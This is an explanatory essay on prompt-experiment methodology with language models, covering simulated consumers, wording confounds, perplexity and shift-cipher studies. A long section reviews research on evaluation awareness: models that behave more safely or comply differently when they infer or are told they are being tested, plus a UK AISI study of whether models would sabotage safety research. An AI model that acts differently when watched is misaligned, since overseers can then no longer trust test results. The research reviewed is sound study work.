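Researchers usually hide the design of an experiment from human participants to keep them from adjusting their answers to suit it. Gui and Toubia instead described the design to the model. In the new instructions, they told it that a customer was answering a survey, that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know it was random. They then asked the model to predict the customer's answer.

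Describing the design reduced GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error from 0.532 to 0.397. The first figure is worse than answering 50% every time, which could never give an error above 0.5, and the second is still large. It also reduced the error of every other GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%.

However, the two sets of instructions differ in more than whether they mention randomisation, so they aren't a minimal pair. The original ones told the model that it was a customer, and the new ones that it was an expert in predicting customers' behaviour. The new ones also gave the price range, which ran from zero to twice the regular price, so the model could infer the regular price from the midpoint. Any of these changes could have reduced the error. A control prompt with the expert role and the price range, but no mention of randomisation, would show how much mentioning randomisation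 contributed.

Kong and colleagues tested the approach on four models, including GPT-5. Describing the experimental design was enough to bring the simulated demand into line with human answers. In two more complex experiments, where participants had to anticipate what others would do, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

Gui and Toubia then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the human survey, with the design either hidden or described, and tested it on product categories left out of the training. In some versions they added 10,000 Amazon records, which included purchases but no cases where someone decided not to buy.

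| Further training | Error with design hidden in the test | Error with design described in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design described | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design described | 0.145 | 0.120 |

With the survey data alone, training made far more difference than the description did. The fourth row is more informative about inference. The Amazon records raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233, but describing the experiment at test time removed almost all of that increase, even though this model had never seen the description in its further training. One explanation is that the ordinary prompt fitted both sources of data, while the description made the survey more probable. A drawback of describing an experiment is that a model may behave differently when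 it can tell that someone is studying it.

### People also fill in missing facts

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, reply that human subjects also guess at what an experiment leaves out. In their example, a simulated employer must hire one of two dishwashers. One has a year's experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour, and the other has none and asks for $13. In half of the scenarios, a $15 minimum wage raises any lower request to $15.

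Across 43 models, the minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by an average of $1.31 an hour when the prompt didn't mention a typical wage, and by $1.98 when it gave a typical wage of $12. The effect on the hired worker's experience grew from about one month to about three. Horton and colleagues accept that Gui and Toubia's criticism explains the difference, since a model that isn't told the typical wage may guess it from the wages applicants request. But they think a human manager would probably do the same. They argue that the experiment does identify the effect of changing the prompt, and that the open question is external validity, or whether that effect carries over to other settings.

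Evidence that predates the current models supports their claim about people. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The description changed all ten background beliefs the study measured. For example, people who were told the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

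But the guessing can still be a problem. If people oppose attacking the country because they take it for an ally, the experiment hasn't measured the effect of its being a democracy. Dafoe and colleagues treat this as a failure to isolate the intended cause. Part of their disagreement with Horton and colleagues is therefore about what the experimenter changed. Random assignment is enough to identify the effect of a change in wording, but not the effect of the one fact that the wording was meant to change.

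People and models can also differ in how much they guess. A person answering a question about milk may remember what it cost last week, but a simulated customer has only the past that the prompt implies. In Gui and Toubia's survey, people's demand fell as the price rose, even though the survey gave them little background.

Dafoe and colleagues compared several remedies. Asking people to think about the scenario in general terms didn't help. Stating background facts helped with those facts and closely related ones, but not with others. The most effective remedy was to put a random event inside the story. In one version, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survives, and the country remains democratic, or dies, and the army takes over. Because the outcome depends on chance, readers can infer little from it about the country's wealth or religion.

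Even saying that something was decided at random doesn't remove every inference. In a study of subsidised childcare, participants read that a lottery decided whether an employee received a place, but those who read that they had won still had different beliefs about the firm from those who read that they had lost. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that the winners may have assumed that there were more places. Similarly, if a prompt says that a shop draws the price of Coke from a hat each morning, a model might make some unusual assumptions about the shop.

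### When the model is the subject

A model that stands in for shoppers has to match real shoppers, so its guess about an expiry date is a source of error. The sourdough experiment studies the model itself, so there is no human answer to match, and the experimenter wants to detect the model's guess that a careless typist is a beginner.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) makes this distinction part of a "dual-validity" framework for psychological research with language models. One kind of validity concerns what a score means, and the other what an experiment can establish about cause and effect. A study that uses a model to label texts mainly has to show that the labels are accurate and reliable. A claim about the model's own behaviour requires evidence of both kinds of validity. A claim that the model simulates people also requires that its results match human data and continue to match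 when the wording changes.

An experiment can show that careless typing shortens the sourdough answer even if the typing changes several of the model's assumptions, but it is then hard to tell which assumption was responsible. The model may infer that the writer is a beginner or that they are using a phone with a small screen, and either could lead it to keep the answer short. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes from earlier research that models can infer a writer's private attributes from innocuous text, so many other assumptions could also be responsible.

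The sentence "I bake for a living" has a similar problem. It makes it unlikely that the user is a beginner, but it may also suggest a commercial kitchen and lead the model to add advice on food safety. If that advice lengthens the answers to careless typing more than the answers to careful typing, the gap between them will shrink even if the model never inferred that the user was a beginner. A statement such as "I've kept this starter going for twenty years" also implies experience, but not a commercial kitchen. If both statements shrink the gap, the implied experience is the more likely reason.

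The experimenter can also borrow the idea of stating the cause in the prompt itself. Two carelessly typed requests could begin "sorry, my keyboard is broken" and "sorry, my kettle is broken". A broken keyboard explains the missing capitals and punctuation, so they should no longer count as evidence about the writer's experience. If the answer after "keyboard" is longer than the answer after "kettle", that supports the inference account. If both answers are equally short, either the typing disrupts the model's processing or the model failed to connect the keyboard with the typing.

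### Language, length, tone and familiarity

Lin lists the model's guesses about unstated background as one of several threats. Conditions may also differ in language, length, the position of information or the model's settings. In a study by Li and Qi, the prompts for simulated Chinese participants were in Chinese and those for simulated Americans were in English, so any difference in the answers could have come from the stated culture or from the language. Lin's solution is to present each cultural identity in both languages. The model may still infer that a Chinese participant who answers in English lives abroad.

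Changing the feature under study often changes the prompt's length too. A prompt that describes a person's culture in three sentences is longer than one that uses a single word, and it may lead the model to write more. Tone is harder to isolate. Lin cites work by Oh and Demberg in which GPT models' moral judgements changed when "Respond with one word only." became "Can you respond with one word only?" The second version is more polite, but it is also longer and is literally a question about ability. Testing politeness would require several polite and several blunt wordings that vary in length and grammar.

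Familiar phrasing can also improve performance, whatever the phrase implies about the writer. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, used a model's own predictions to measure how familiar a prompt was. Perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(token<sub>i</sub> | earlier tokens))

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means more expected text. Gonen and colleagues used it as a substitute for counting phrases in the training data, where they could find only 9 of their 108 prompts for a news classification task word for word.

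On that task, OPT-175B, an open model from 2022, was right 40.9% of the time after "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time after "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Across all the wordings, perplexity had a correlation of −0.77 with accuracy, so the more familiar prompts usually did better. On film reviews, however, the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant, and on a grammar task there was almost none. Familiar wording therefore tended to help the models of that time, but not on every task, and its effect can be hard to separate from that of clarity. The word "label" also suits a prompt that ends with a list of labels, as these did.

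An experimenter can compare the perplexity of the prompts in each condition and choose control edits that raise it by a similar amount. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares perplexity token by token to calculate how much of the difference between two prompts comes from the words that are supposed to matter. If that share is very small, the edit has also changed how predictable the rest of the prompt is. Prompts with similar perplexity can still have different implications. For example, a baker's jargon and a beginner's misspelling can be equally unpredictable.

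### Asking what else the model assumes

Experimenters can use Gui and Toubia's blanks to check any prompt experiment. They take the prompt from each condition, add an unfinished statement about something the prompt leaves open, and sample many completions in fresh sessions. For the sourdough requests, the statement could be "The person who wrote this has been baking bread for ___ years and is typing on a ___." If the years differ between careful and careless typing but the device doesn't, this supports the beginner explanation. If both differ, the experimenter needs to add a condition that states the device.

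Dafoe and colleagues call such checks placebo tests. They recommend asking about something that the wording might lead people to revise their beliefs about, that could affect the main answer, and that the feature under study wouldn't change in reality. For example, they asked what the country had been like ten years earlier, so that people wouldn't treat its wealth as a result of its present government.

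The completions are only indirect evidence of what the model assumed when it wrote the original answer. An unfinished statement about baking experience may prompt a guess that the model wouldn't otherwise have made, or one that doesn't affect its advice. Models' descriptions of themselves can also differ from their behaviour. Lin cites research in which a model's questionnaire answers suggested low extraversion, while its replies to open-ended scenarios were highly extraverted. Asking a model why it gave a short answer is therefore a poor substitute for having it fill in the blanks, where it at least has to predict something about the writer rather than explain its own reasons.

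The experimenter can use the completions to decide which assumptions to test directly. One version would state the writer's baking experience in both requests, and another would state the device in both. If stating the device closes the gap in length and stating the experience doesn't, the model was probably writing for a phone screen, even if its completions suggested otherwise.

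## When the model infers that it is being tested

A prompt written for an experiment may lead the model to infer that it is being tested. If that inference affects its answers, the experiment shows how the model behaves when tested, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use.

Holtzman and Tan think this problem doesn't arise. They argue that language models are easier to study than people partly because models "do not suffer from observer effects". An observer effect occurs when people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. They may try harder than usual, or guess what the researcher hopes to find and supply it.

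Holtzman and Tan are right in the sense that recording a model's output doesn't alter it, and a model in a fresh session carries nothing over from earlier trials. But the prompt itself can reveal that the model is being tested, and this should matter by their own argument from sensitivity. If a model fits its answers to the author and setting that the wording implies, it may also fit them to a setting in which a researcher is testing a language model.

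Researchers call a model's detection of a test evaluation awareness. The term covers three things that need separate evidence:

- When asked, the model can sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use.
- During a task, the model writes without prompting that it may be in a test.
- The model behaves differently because it has detected a test.

### Sorting transcripts

The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, in which Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asked whether each came from an evaluation. According to Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, leading models reached an AUC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random one from ordinary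 use, so 0.5 is chance.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) repeated the test on 37 open models with 500 chat transcripts. Twenty-four of the models beat chance, and the best reached an AUC of 0.714. Instruction tuning raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by only about 0.07.

Some of this ability is probably just recognizing layout. Devbunova trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. Another model then rewrote the users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, and the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting the requests in academic prose had almost no effect.

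Nayan and colleagues found much the same in models' own answers. On Devbunova's dataset, which varies layout and purpose independently, the AUC of Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and no model scored above 0.622. These results may overstate the failure, because the dataset's casual-format tests are the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark, and one line of conversation contains little evidence that it belongs to a test.

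In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) also object that sorting transcripts into tests and real use is different from recognising one's own situation. A network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without any information about whether its own computer is indoors.

Researchers can get closer to the model's own situation by loading a transcript into its context as if it were the model's own conversation, and then asking about it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used this method at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), following Needham and colleagues. In a later round of tests, UK AISI found that models had little ability to recognise that they hadn't written the earlier turns, so a loaded transcript may be a fair substitute for a real conversation. The question still raises a possibility the model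 might not have considered by itself.

A model that sorts well also doesn't necessarily change its behaviour much. Among Nayan and colleagues' models, those that sorted better were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (rank correlation −0.79).

### Statements during a task

Unprompted statements are better evidence about the model's own situation. When the models reasoned before answering in Souly and colleagues' scenarios, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. Many of these mentions had little weight, since the models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. The later UK AISI tests found notably elevated rates in a preview of Claude Opus 4.7.

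An evaluation can become unusable when the model often says that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason.

A model's reasoning is harder to interpret when it doesn't mention a test. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) searched 35,095 pieces of reasoning by the model deepseek-v4-pro and found no explicit reference to a benchmark, test or experiment. That is reassuring, but a model could infer that it is being tested without writing it down. Heidari and colleagues compared six open models' statements with the results of a probe for internal signs of evaluation, and the correlation never reached 0.19. The low correlation is only weak evidence that the models were aware of being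 tested and didn't say so. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, which left little variation to correlate with the probe's results, and the probe may have been detecting layout, as Devbunova's did.

Researchers may also be tempted to compare runs in which a model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) gave three open models harmful requests, such as drafting a phishing email. One of the models, QwQ-32B, carried out 16.4% of the requests when its reasoning hinted at a test and 38.8% when it didn't.

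This comparison is correlational, because nobody controlled whether the model suspected a test. A blatantly harmful request makes both refusal and suspicion more likely, so the two will occur together even if neither causes the other. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests that raised no suspicion were less harmful. Comparing repeated runs of one prompt would remove this problem, but a model already about to refuse may still mention a test as one of its reasons.

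Their intervention gives some reason to doubt that suspicion causes the gap. By editing the model's weights, they raised the share of QwQ's answers that hinted at a test from 17.7% to 57.9%. If suspicion itself lowered compliance by 22 points, the edit should have lowered overall compliance by about 9 points. They saw no significant change, although they warn that their scoring may have missed subtle refusals.

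Discarding every run that mentions a test has a similar weakness, since it selects runs by something the model wrote. It is still a useful check when such runs are rare. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared preference cues from the user with preference cues from a tool. Models mentioned a test in 2.7% of runs with the user's cues and 0.9% with the tool's. Removing those runs narrowed the measured gap between the two sources by no more than 0.002 in any model.

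### Adding test cues to the prompt

An experimenter can avoid these problems by adding the test cue. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Faking*, told models in the system prompt that they were undergoing a formal evaluation. DeepSeek-V3's rate of safe answers to harmful requests rose from 55% to 100%. But the message also gave the evaluation's theme, metrics and possible consequences, so it revealed both that a test was taking place and which behaviour would score well.

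Another of their comparisons shows that a model's statements about being tested may explain little about its behavior. They gave models a memory containing either five ordinary conversations or the five most recent test records, and added a note implying that no evaluation was under way. Mistral-Large mentioned being evaluated in 0% of cases with the ordinary memory and 6% with the test records, but its rate of safe answers rose from 6% to 72%. It may have inferred a test without saying so. It may also have copied the cautious answers in its own records, in which case inferring a test did not cause the increase.

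*HarvestBench* (2026) separates telling a model that it is being tested from telling it what the test measures. In the game, a model can pay to avoid running over animals, and the usual briefing doesn't reveal that their treatment is scored. One new briefing told the model that it was being evaluated and that its actions were being recorded. Another added that the treatment of animals was part of the score.

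| Model | Animals killed, usual briefing | Told of the evaluation | Told that animals are scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 10% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | no significant change | under 1% |

Sonnet 5's fall from 19% to 10% is an observer effect in the ordinary sense, so Holtzman and Tan's claim is too strong. They could reply that the model responded to words in the prompt, which an experimenter can leave out. That is true of an announcement of the test, but an experimenter can't deliberately leave out cues they haven't noticed.

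The table also suggests that much of Fan and colleagues' result came from disclosing the theme and the metrics. In both Claude models, naming the scored behaviour had a far larger effect than announcing the evaluation.

A change in behaviour after a test cue also doesn't always mean that the model inferred a test. Nayan and colleagues added different framings to harmful requests and averaged the results over 35 models. Models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, and with 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response. But compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said that the situation was real. If mentioning a grader had lowered compliance by making models infer a test, saying that the situation was real should have raised it. Perhaps both framings suggested that the answer would matter. Two other framings left the average at 18.1%, so the extra text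 alone doesn't explain the fall.

Scoring the answers by key words would have hidden most of these effects. When a language model judged the answers, 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing differed significantly from the original, but only one did when software searched for key words.

### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and alter the model's internal signal for being in a test. Abdelnabi and Salem did this with 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a tool call. One version in each pair named a real institution and the other named an invented one, such as "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the task.

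| Model | Institution | Unedited model | Edited away from testing | Edited towards testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Real | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| QwQ-32B | Invented | 70% | 53% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | Real | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | Invented | 38% | 68% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Real | 12% | 9% | 28% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Invented | 21% | 15% | 40% |

All three unedited models complied more often when the institution was invented. This isn't clear evidence that they were responding to signs of a test, because forging a transcript from a university that doesn't exist also does less harm.

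The edits seem to address this problem because they leave the prompt unchanged. In QwQ and Distill-Qwen, strengthening the testing signal raised compliance and weakening it lowered compliance. In Qwen3, both edits raised compliance, but weakening the signal raised it far more. The weakening edits could be up to five times as large as the strengthening ones, so in Qwen3 they may have damaged the model's tendency to refuse as well as its detection of tests. An equally large edit in a random direction would show whether that happened.

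Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overlap in QwQ-32B in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They looked for neurons (single units of the network) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the model's reasoning. When they held 5,000 of these neurons at the level usual in the other sentences, they almost eliminated mentions of a test and also reduced refusals.

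Much of the drop in refusals occurred because the same neurons contribute both to refusal and to the model's statements that it is being tested. Refusals fell even in runs that contained no mention of a test, and the loss of such mentions explained only 4 to 10% of the drop. One of the neurons directly promoted words such as "refuse" and "avoid". When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the neurons' contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned, while mentions of a test stayed rare. The other half could have been lost because the model stopped inferring, without saying so, that it was being tested, or because of something else that these neurons do.

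### The UK AISI case study

If test cues can change behaviour, an obvious response is to make the test look like real use. Souly and colleagues attempted this in a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They simulated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with another model playing the user and inventing the results of the tools. To check the simulation, they compared three kinds of transcript:

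| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| Summaries of those tasks, run again | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | Safety research with a chance to sabotage it | Simulated |

The researchers showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to be a test. When both contained ordinary tasks, most models were right less than half the time, and the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, was right 62% of the time. The simulated environment in these transcripts therefore contained few clues that the models could use to identify it as a test.

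The models did recognise the sabotage scenarios, and their explanations often mentioned that these were more sensitive and had higher stakes than the real transcripts. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but the near-chance figures don't support that finding, because they come from different tasks.

Souly and colleagues call this kind of recognition task-driven, as opposed to environment-driven, and argue that it is less damaging. A model that finds a task suspicious in a test should find the same task suspicious in real use, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This holds only if the model is also given such tasks in real use. The table has no row for sabotage opportunities in a real environment, and the researchers acknowledge that models probably don't yet work in many of the high-stakes situations they want to study.

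*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that the plausibility of the task affected the model's awareness of being tested, while the realism of the scenario did not. Making the scenario more realistic may therefore do little if the task is implausible. Awareness also disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking, so a prompt can create the awareness it is meant to measure.

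The measured rate of test mentions also depends on which attempts are counted. In the UK AISI simulation, the model running the scenario could go back and try a different approach, and it often did so after the tested model had refused or mentioned a test. The final attempt therefore tends to contain fewer mentions than earlier ones. Souly and colleagues report rates for the final attempt, for any attempt, and averaged over all attempts.

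### Disclosure or concealment

In Gui and Toubia's price experiment, describing the design to the model removed an ambiguity and brought its answers closer to people's, but in HarvestBench, describing the scoring almost eliminated the behaviour under study. Whether to tell the model about the setup therefore depends on what the experimenter wants to learn.

If the model is predicting how people would answer, its own behavior isn't being studied, so the experimenter can describe the design in full. The same usually applies to tests of ability, because a model that hasn't been told what counts as a good answer may fail for that reason alone. A model that detects such a test might underperform, but, as Fan and colleagues point out, it can rarely do better than its abilities allow.

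Concealing the test suits studies of propensity, meaning how readily a model does something without being told to. The prompt should at least not reveal which behaviour is being scored. Adding a condition that announces the test, as in HarvestBench, shows how much the results depend on concealment. If the announcement changes nothing, it is less likely that a cue the experimenter missed distorted the main result. If the results change a lot, the experimenter needs better evidence that the model didn't detect the test when it was unannounced.

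When comparing two wordings, a model's inference that it is being tested causes the most trouble if one wording makes that inference more likely than the other. If a model is equally likely to infer a test from the carefully and the carelessly typed sourdough requests, the inference can't create a difference in response length, though it might enlarge or shrink one. But a request with errors in half its words may look like a test of how models cope with errors. A difference in length attributed to careless typing could then arise because the model inferred a test.

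To check, the experimenter can add "This is a test of a language model" to both requests, which should make the model about equally likely to infer a test in each. If careless typing still shortens the answer, a difference in suspicion probably isn't the reason. If the effect disappears, careless typing may have worked by suggesting a test, or the model may have inferred from the added sentence that no hurried beginner was waiting for an answer. A sentence that makes the request seem real, such as "I need to feed it before work", could help to separate these explanations. It should weaken the effect of careless typing if that effect comes from suggesting a test, but not if the model infers a beginner.

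Nayan and colleagues also recommend a control with two identical conditions. When they sent the same harmless prompts through their system under different labels, the results differed by an average of 0.0014, so random variation and scoring errors couldn't explain framing effects of several points.

Records of real use provide prompts that no experimenter wrote. Comparing carefully and carelessly typed baking questions in these records would show only a correlation, since careless typists may also ask simpler questions. A better method is to take real requests, with permission, and change only the typing. The topics and phrasing come from real users, and the experimenter still controls the difference between conditions. For behaviour that is rare in ordinary use, such as sabotaging research, suitable records may not exist.

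## What prompt experiments show about abilities and training

When a model answers wrongly, it may lack the ability being tested, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Experimenters can often tell which by changing the wording. The pattern of right and wrong answers sometimes also indicates what text the model learned from. The best-known work of this kind is the cipher study that Holtzman and Tan chose to illustrate prompting studies.

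### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, known as rot-1, "bread" becomes "csfbe". All 25 shifts use the same procedure, and anyone who can undo rot-1 can undo rot-2 by doing it twice. But some shifts are much more common online than others. Forum users hide spoilers in rot-13, Julius Caesar used rot-3, and tutorials often start with rot-1. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) studies shift ciphers mainly because how hard a shift is has little to do with how common it is.

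In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode 100 news sentences in each of the 25 shift ciphers. Every prompt named the shift and included a solved example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences in rot-1, 76% in rot-3 and 51% in rot-13. It scored below 3% on every other shift, including 2% on rot-2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on rot-13 and zero on the rest.

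In C4, a large collection of web text, the three most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. Difficulty can't explain the scores, because rot-2 takes less counting than rot-3, and GPT-4 did far better on rot-13 than on any shift from 4 to 12. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on rot-1 and rot-3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI hasn't published, may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

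This evidence is correlational, since nobody varied the training text. A comparison of sorting tasks makes it stronger.

| Task | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | 95,942 | 80% |
| Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 629 | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | 21,562 | 82% |
| Sort numbers in descending order | 31,378 | 80% |

GPT-4's accuracy fell on reversed orders only when those orders were also rare. It did not fall on descending numbers, so a general difficulty with reversed orders doesn't explain the drop.

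### Why decoding was easier than encoding

GPT-4 decoded 51% of sentences in rot-13 but encoded only 21%. Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places in a 26-letter alphabet, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. The gap therefore can't mean that encoding is the harder operation, as it could for most codes. The difference is in the text the model has to write. Decoding produces an English sentence, while encoding produces a string of letters that almost never occurs in ordinary text.

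McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

Here p(input | output) measures how well an answer fits the coded text, and p(output) is how probable the answer is as a piece of writing. If a model could decode the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit, so p(output) wouldn't matter. If it decodes imperfectly, several answers remain possible. Suppose p(input | output) is 20 times as high for "owl" as for "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable at the end of a sentence about people building a bridge of their own. Then "own" is 50 times as probable overall. GPT-4 made this mistake, answering "own" when the researchers had put "owl" in the sentence.

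GPT-4's accuracy at decoding the rot-13 cipher fell from 51% to 13% when words in the encoded sentences were replaced and shuffled to make the sentences improbable. On rot-10, which GPT-4 could barely decode, one of its answers was the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

Some errors came from the wording of the prompt. When decoding rot-2, GPT-4 turned a sentence about a decision and the political climate into one about decryption and a programming language. "Decision" is a much more common word than "decryption", so p(output) alone would have favoured the right answer. The instructions had mentioned ciphers, and GPT-4 seems to have treated this as evidence about the subject of the hidden sentence as well as a description of the task.

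Mentioning a familiar context can also help. In another test, the models had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both did much better when an added sentence mentioned the conversion. As a control, McCoy and colleagues instead added a sentence saying only that the task was to return an answer based on an input. That improved accuracy too, but by less, so part of the benefit didn't depend on mentioning temperature.

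Mentioning temperature may have produced the rest of the benefit by bringing out a general skill at this calculation, or by helping the models recall conversions they had memorised. To make recall less likely, the researchers used only numbers above 500 that weren't multiples of ten. This excluded 99.8% of the conversions they found in a sample of C4, but they still couldn't rule out recall.

These results don't show that GPT-4 was incapable of decoding rot-2. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), claims only that some tasks are harder for models than others. That claim still holds under a better prompt if the gap in accuracy remains. Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's decoding accuracy considerably, but GPT-4 still did best on the common shifts.

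### Retests on newer models

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of each task, but it did so well on both that a difference might not have shown. When the researchers made the hidden sentences less probable, o1 decoded rot-13 better than rot-12. Its decoding accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

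The model o1 scored 100% when forming a word from the first letters of a list and 99.9% when using the second letters, but it used far more hidden reasoning tokens for the second letters. In three of the other four pairs of tasks, its token use was almost the same for both tasks.

Later models have surpassed most of these scores. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) tested models on seven-letter strings and averaged the results over all 25 shifts. With a plain step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored 79.5% and o3-mini, set to high reasoning effort, scored 98.4%. Both models are now old. The hidden strings were all fairly probable, so the test couldn't show whether models still did worse when the answer was improbable.

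Chen and colleagues also used a prompt that asked the model to identify a strategy before solving the problem. With that prompt, o3-mini's score fell from 98.4% to 24.6%, a drop they attribute to answers in the wrong format. Someone who had tried only this prompt could have concluded that o3-mini was bad at ciphers.

In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) compared real words with random strings. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy at the end of 2024. Each figure is based on 25 texts.

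| Task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode real words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode random strings | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode real words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode random strings | 4% | 0% | 4% |

GPT-4o wrote out each letter's replacement when decoding but not when encoding. The gap between the two tasks could therefore come from the written steps, the kind of text produced, or both. An experimenter could separate these causes by asking GPT-4o to write out the steps in both tasks.

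When decoding, GPT-4o did better at the common shift of 3 only on real words, which suggests that it had memorised how some words look in that cipher. If it had learned a more reliable procedure for that shift, it should have done better on random strings too. Each figure is based on 25 texts, so this is tentative, but Musawi and Lu also favour memorisation.

Other prompts asked GPT-4o for a table of letter replacements or a program. The replacements in its tables were all correct, but for real words at a shift of 6, only 10% of the answers it gave with the tables were right. Its programs gave the correct answer every time the researchers ran them. GPT-4o could state the rule in two forms without reliably applying it. Whether this counts as being able to solve the cipher depends on whether GPT-4o is allowed to run its own code.

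The small reasoning model QwQ-32B scored zero at decoding random strings because it kept questioning answers that weren't English and reached the token limit without giving a final one. The score is weak evidence about its ability to shift letters, since the model seems to have assumed that a coded message would make sense. Telling the model that the message is meaningless would test this.

### Irrelevant instructions and random labels

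In the cipher results, models responded to differences that people would expect to be unimportant. Two papers from 2022 found that models also ignored parts of the prompt that people would consider essential.

Webson and Pavlick (2022), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 prompts for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked that question directly, while others contained an irrelevant remark about boiling fish flakes for stock or a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news. When models learned from a few labelled examples, many of the irrelevant and misleading prompts worked as well as the sensible ones. The choice of answer words mattered much more, and models learned far more slowly when they had to answer "yes" to mean no and "no" to mean yes.

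This showed that a model may do well after an instruction without having used it. It didn't show that the models were unable to follow instructions, because they could have identified the task from the labelled examples alone. Models that had no examples may have identified it from the pairs of sentences and the yes-or-no format.

A follow-up, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), tested the assumption that people would do badly with such prompts. People also ignored irrelevant instructions and did the underlying task well, but they followed misleading instructions, which the models often didn't. So when a model does the task well despite a misleading instruction, that may be a sign that it reads prompts differently from a person, but doing well despite an irrelevant one is not.

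In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in worked classification examples with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than about five percentage points. It fell further when they changed the set of possible labels, took the example texts from an unrelated source, or broke the format. The models they tested therefore didn't need correct pairings of text and label to benefit from examples. This fits Xie and colleagues' account, in which examples mainly help a model identify a task it has already learned.

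Random labels are a mild test, however, because in a task with two labels about half of them are correct by chance, and the wrong ones don't consistently support any other rule. Reversing every label consistently supports the opposite rule. Suppose each reversed example favours the reversed rule by 9 to 1, and the model's initial odds are a million to 1 in favour of the ordinary rule. Seven reversed examples would then be enough to change its answer, whereas random labels would on average leave the odds unchanged.

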